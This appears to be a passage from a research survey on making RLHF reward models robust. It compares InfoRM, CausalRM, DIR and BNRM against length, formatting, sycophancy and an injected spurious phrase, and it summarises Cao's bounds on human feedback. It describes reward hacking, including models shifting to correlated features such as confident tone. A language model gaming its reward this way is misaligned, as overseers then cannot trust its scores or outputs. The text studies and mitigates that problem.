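Language models trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the bottleneck, which they say removes information irrelevant to human preference. But training pushes the bottleneck to drop length only if, once the level of detail is known, length doesn't help predict which answer people prefer. If people choose the longer of two equally detailed answers, the bottleneck may keep length, as it may keep any other spurious feature that predicts the labels.

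Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ran a more direct test while developing a competing method, CausalRM. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. If the additions are independent, choosing the answer with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither have it, picks the preferred answer 80% of the time on the training data. That is higher than the accuracy of standard reward models and InfoRM on ordinary dialogue, which was about 71%.

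The table shows these reward models' results in per cent. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the reward models trained and tested with the added phrase. Before reinforcement learning, the language model answered 66.9% of the maths questions correctly.

| Reward model | Choices predicted, maths | Maths answers correct after training | Choices predicted, dialogue | Change with the added phrase |
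|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 67.8 | 70.6 | −11.4 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 | 70.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 | 72.3 | −1.7 |

InfoRM still lost accuracy, so the bottleneck did not fully remove the cue. But it lost much less than the standard model, even though the objective rewards keeping such a good predictor. This is possibly because the noise and the pull towards a standard normal distribution limit how much any single cue can change the score.

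The maths results are much worse for InfoRM. It predicted choices almost as well as the standard model, but the language model trained on it lost 19 percentage points, and its predicted reward and true accuracy diverged widely. A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs therefore poorly predicts what happens when a language model optimises its score. Yang and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak result for InfoRM and may have tuned it less carefully than its designers would have. InfoRM did better in their dialogue tests, which were judged by the model Qwen3-Max. CausalRM won 46% of comparisons with InfoRM and lost 17%, while it won 55% and lost 12% against the standard reward model.

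These experiments don't show how much of InfoRM's benefit comes from penalising information, because InfoRM also adds noise and an extra scoring network. Miao and colleagues compared several values of λ on Llama2-7B and got the highest win rate at 0.1. At lower values, outliers became common late in training, which suggests that the penalty matters. Running the same network with λ at zero, as Goyal and colleagues did for InfoBot, would show how much the other changes contribute.

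### Naming the bias

Li and colleagues argue that general compression "cannot guarantee" the removal of a bias, because nothing in the objective mentions it. Their method, DIR, requires the designer to name the attribute b, such as which answer is longer. It then maximises

I(prediction; texts) − λ I(prediction; b)

In practice, a second network predicts the attribute b from the reward model's internal signals. The reward model is penalized according to how much better this network predicts the attribute of the pair that produced those signals than the attributes of other pairs. Li and colleagues applied the method to length, formatting and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and report that it reduced all three biases and improved the trained language models.

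Unlike Wen and colleagues' adversary for the previous action, this penalty applies to all the information about b, including what a good judgement would reveal. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. A reward model whose choices carry no information about length must pick the longer answer half the time, so it is wrong in at least 20% of pairs. The designer therefore has to choose a λ that removes only some of the dependence on length.

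Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how a language model that is no longer rewarded for longer answers may shift to correlated features, such as sounding confident. The usual test scores can look the same whether a correction has worked, moved the bias elsewhere or gone too far. The paper proves that one can distinguish these cases by examining the newly trained model's answers and tracking the features the correction did not target.

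### Separate codes and sparse factors

CausalRM tries to avoid the need to name the bias. It splits the code into a part for the causes of human preference and a part for everything else, and computes the score from the causal part alone. An InfoRM-style penalty limits the information in both parts. Training with an adversary like Wen and colleagues' is meant to make the non-causal part less predictive of people's choices. A further term requires the two parts together to reproduce the language model's original internal signals, so that the encoder cannot discard information the score doesn't use.

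Despite the method's name, its objective does not identify causes. The adversary pushes information that predicts people's choices out of the non-causal part. If length predicts those choices, the objective favours putting length in the causal part, along with the quality of the answer. The method can separate predictive features from irrelevant details, but it has no information for separating spurious features from core ones. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that CausalRM relied less on the added phrase than InfoRM did. Its average score for maths answers also hardly varied with their length, whereas the other reward models tended to give longer answers lower scores.

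Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use sparsity instead. Their model, BNRM, computes the score as

r = Σ_k θ_k Φ_k

where θ_k is the strength of factor k in a particular answer and Φ_k is the weight of that factor for all answers. Neither can be negative, and training encourages most of them to be close to zero. A weight near zero switches a factor off everywhere, even when it is strong in a particular answer.

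BNRM's training objective subtracts the KL divergence between the distribution of θ and a fixed reference distribution. InfoRM uses the same kind of variational bound, but its reference is centred on zero, while BNRM's favours small positive values. A second KL term applies to the weights Φ, so BNRM also limits some of the information that the reward model stores, as Achille and Soatto did for image classifiers.

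Duan and colleagues measured length bias on a difficult set of comparisons in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for BNRM. That is a large improvement, but a good judge's scores should, if anything, fall with length on these pairs. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with BNRM. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the trained model in 51% and the original in 31%. Training with BNRM therefore helped, but these comparisons don't show whether it helped more than training with another reward model would have.

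Duan and colleagues tested InfoRM and confirmed its advantage on unfamiliar data. With 40,000 training pairs and a small Gemma model, InfoRM scored 71.2 on RewardBench, against 64.5 for a standard reward model and 72.5 for BNRM. No experiment compares CausalRM with BNRM, and their results come from different language models and datasets.

### The limits of human feedback

The people who give feedback are also limited, and a reward model learns their shortcuts along with their values. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person as a channel with two stages. The first runs from what the person really wants (U) to the judgement they form (H), and is restricted by their limited attention and knowledge. The second runs from H to the feedback they give (Y), and is restricted by the form of the feedback. A choice between two answers, for instance, carries at most one bit. Since neither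 stage can add information about U, the feedback carries no more information about U than the smaller of the two stages' capacities. C is this limit averaged over contexts.

Cao derives a lower bound on error from Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited information. Suppose U is one of M equally likely targets and each requires a different response. If the right response has a loss of at most ε and every wrong one at least ε + Δ, the average loss of any system that acts on the feedback is at least

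(ε + Δ) (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

with C in bits, or zero if this is negative. Take a loss of 0 for the right response and 1 for a wrong one. With 1,024 targets and 4 bits of feedback, a system must be wrong at least half the time. An error rate of 10% requires at least 8 bits, or 17 bits if there are about a million targets.

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot get past this bound, since the number of labels does not appear in it. But in this model the system responds to each target after a single piece of feedback. When many labels concern the same target, as when people with stable values compare thousands of answers, their information can add up. For example, ten accurate answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions, each carrying one bit, identify one target among 1,024. More labels do not help when people lose the same information every time, for example because none of them can tell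 a correct proof from a wrong one stated confidently.

The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which relates a system's true loss to its loss on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ training loss + √((K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of labels and K is the KL divergence between the distribution of the network's weights after training and one chosen beforehand. Cao shows that K is on average at most

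m C + m I(U;S) + ρ + K₀

Here C is in nats, I(U;S) is the information the context S gives about the target, and K₀ measures how poorly the distribution chosen beforehand fits the typical result of training. The remaining term, ρ, limits how much information the weights store about the particular labels beyond the targets themselves.

This bound is weak because the limit on K grows in proportion to the number of labels. Keeping only the term m C leaves a possible gap of √(C/2) between true and training loss, however many labels there are. As in Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee, this factor is uninformative once C reaches 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. A larger capacity lowers the lower bound but raises this upper bound, so the upper bound gives no reason to expect that better feedback makes a system better.

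The two bounds apply to the same quantity only under strict conditions. The training data must come from the same artificial mixture of M targets, the loss developers can observe must match the true loss on average, feedback on different examples must be independent, and training must keep ρ small. Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real people to future work.

Cao also uses ρ to explain reward hacking. Once a network has learned what the labels reveal about people's wishes, further training can only fit other regularities in the feedback. A person with two minutes to compare two long answers may judge quality by length, and their choices will then consistently favour longer answers. A bottleneck in the reward model may keep this preference, but giving people more time or better tools for checking answers could weaken it in the labels.
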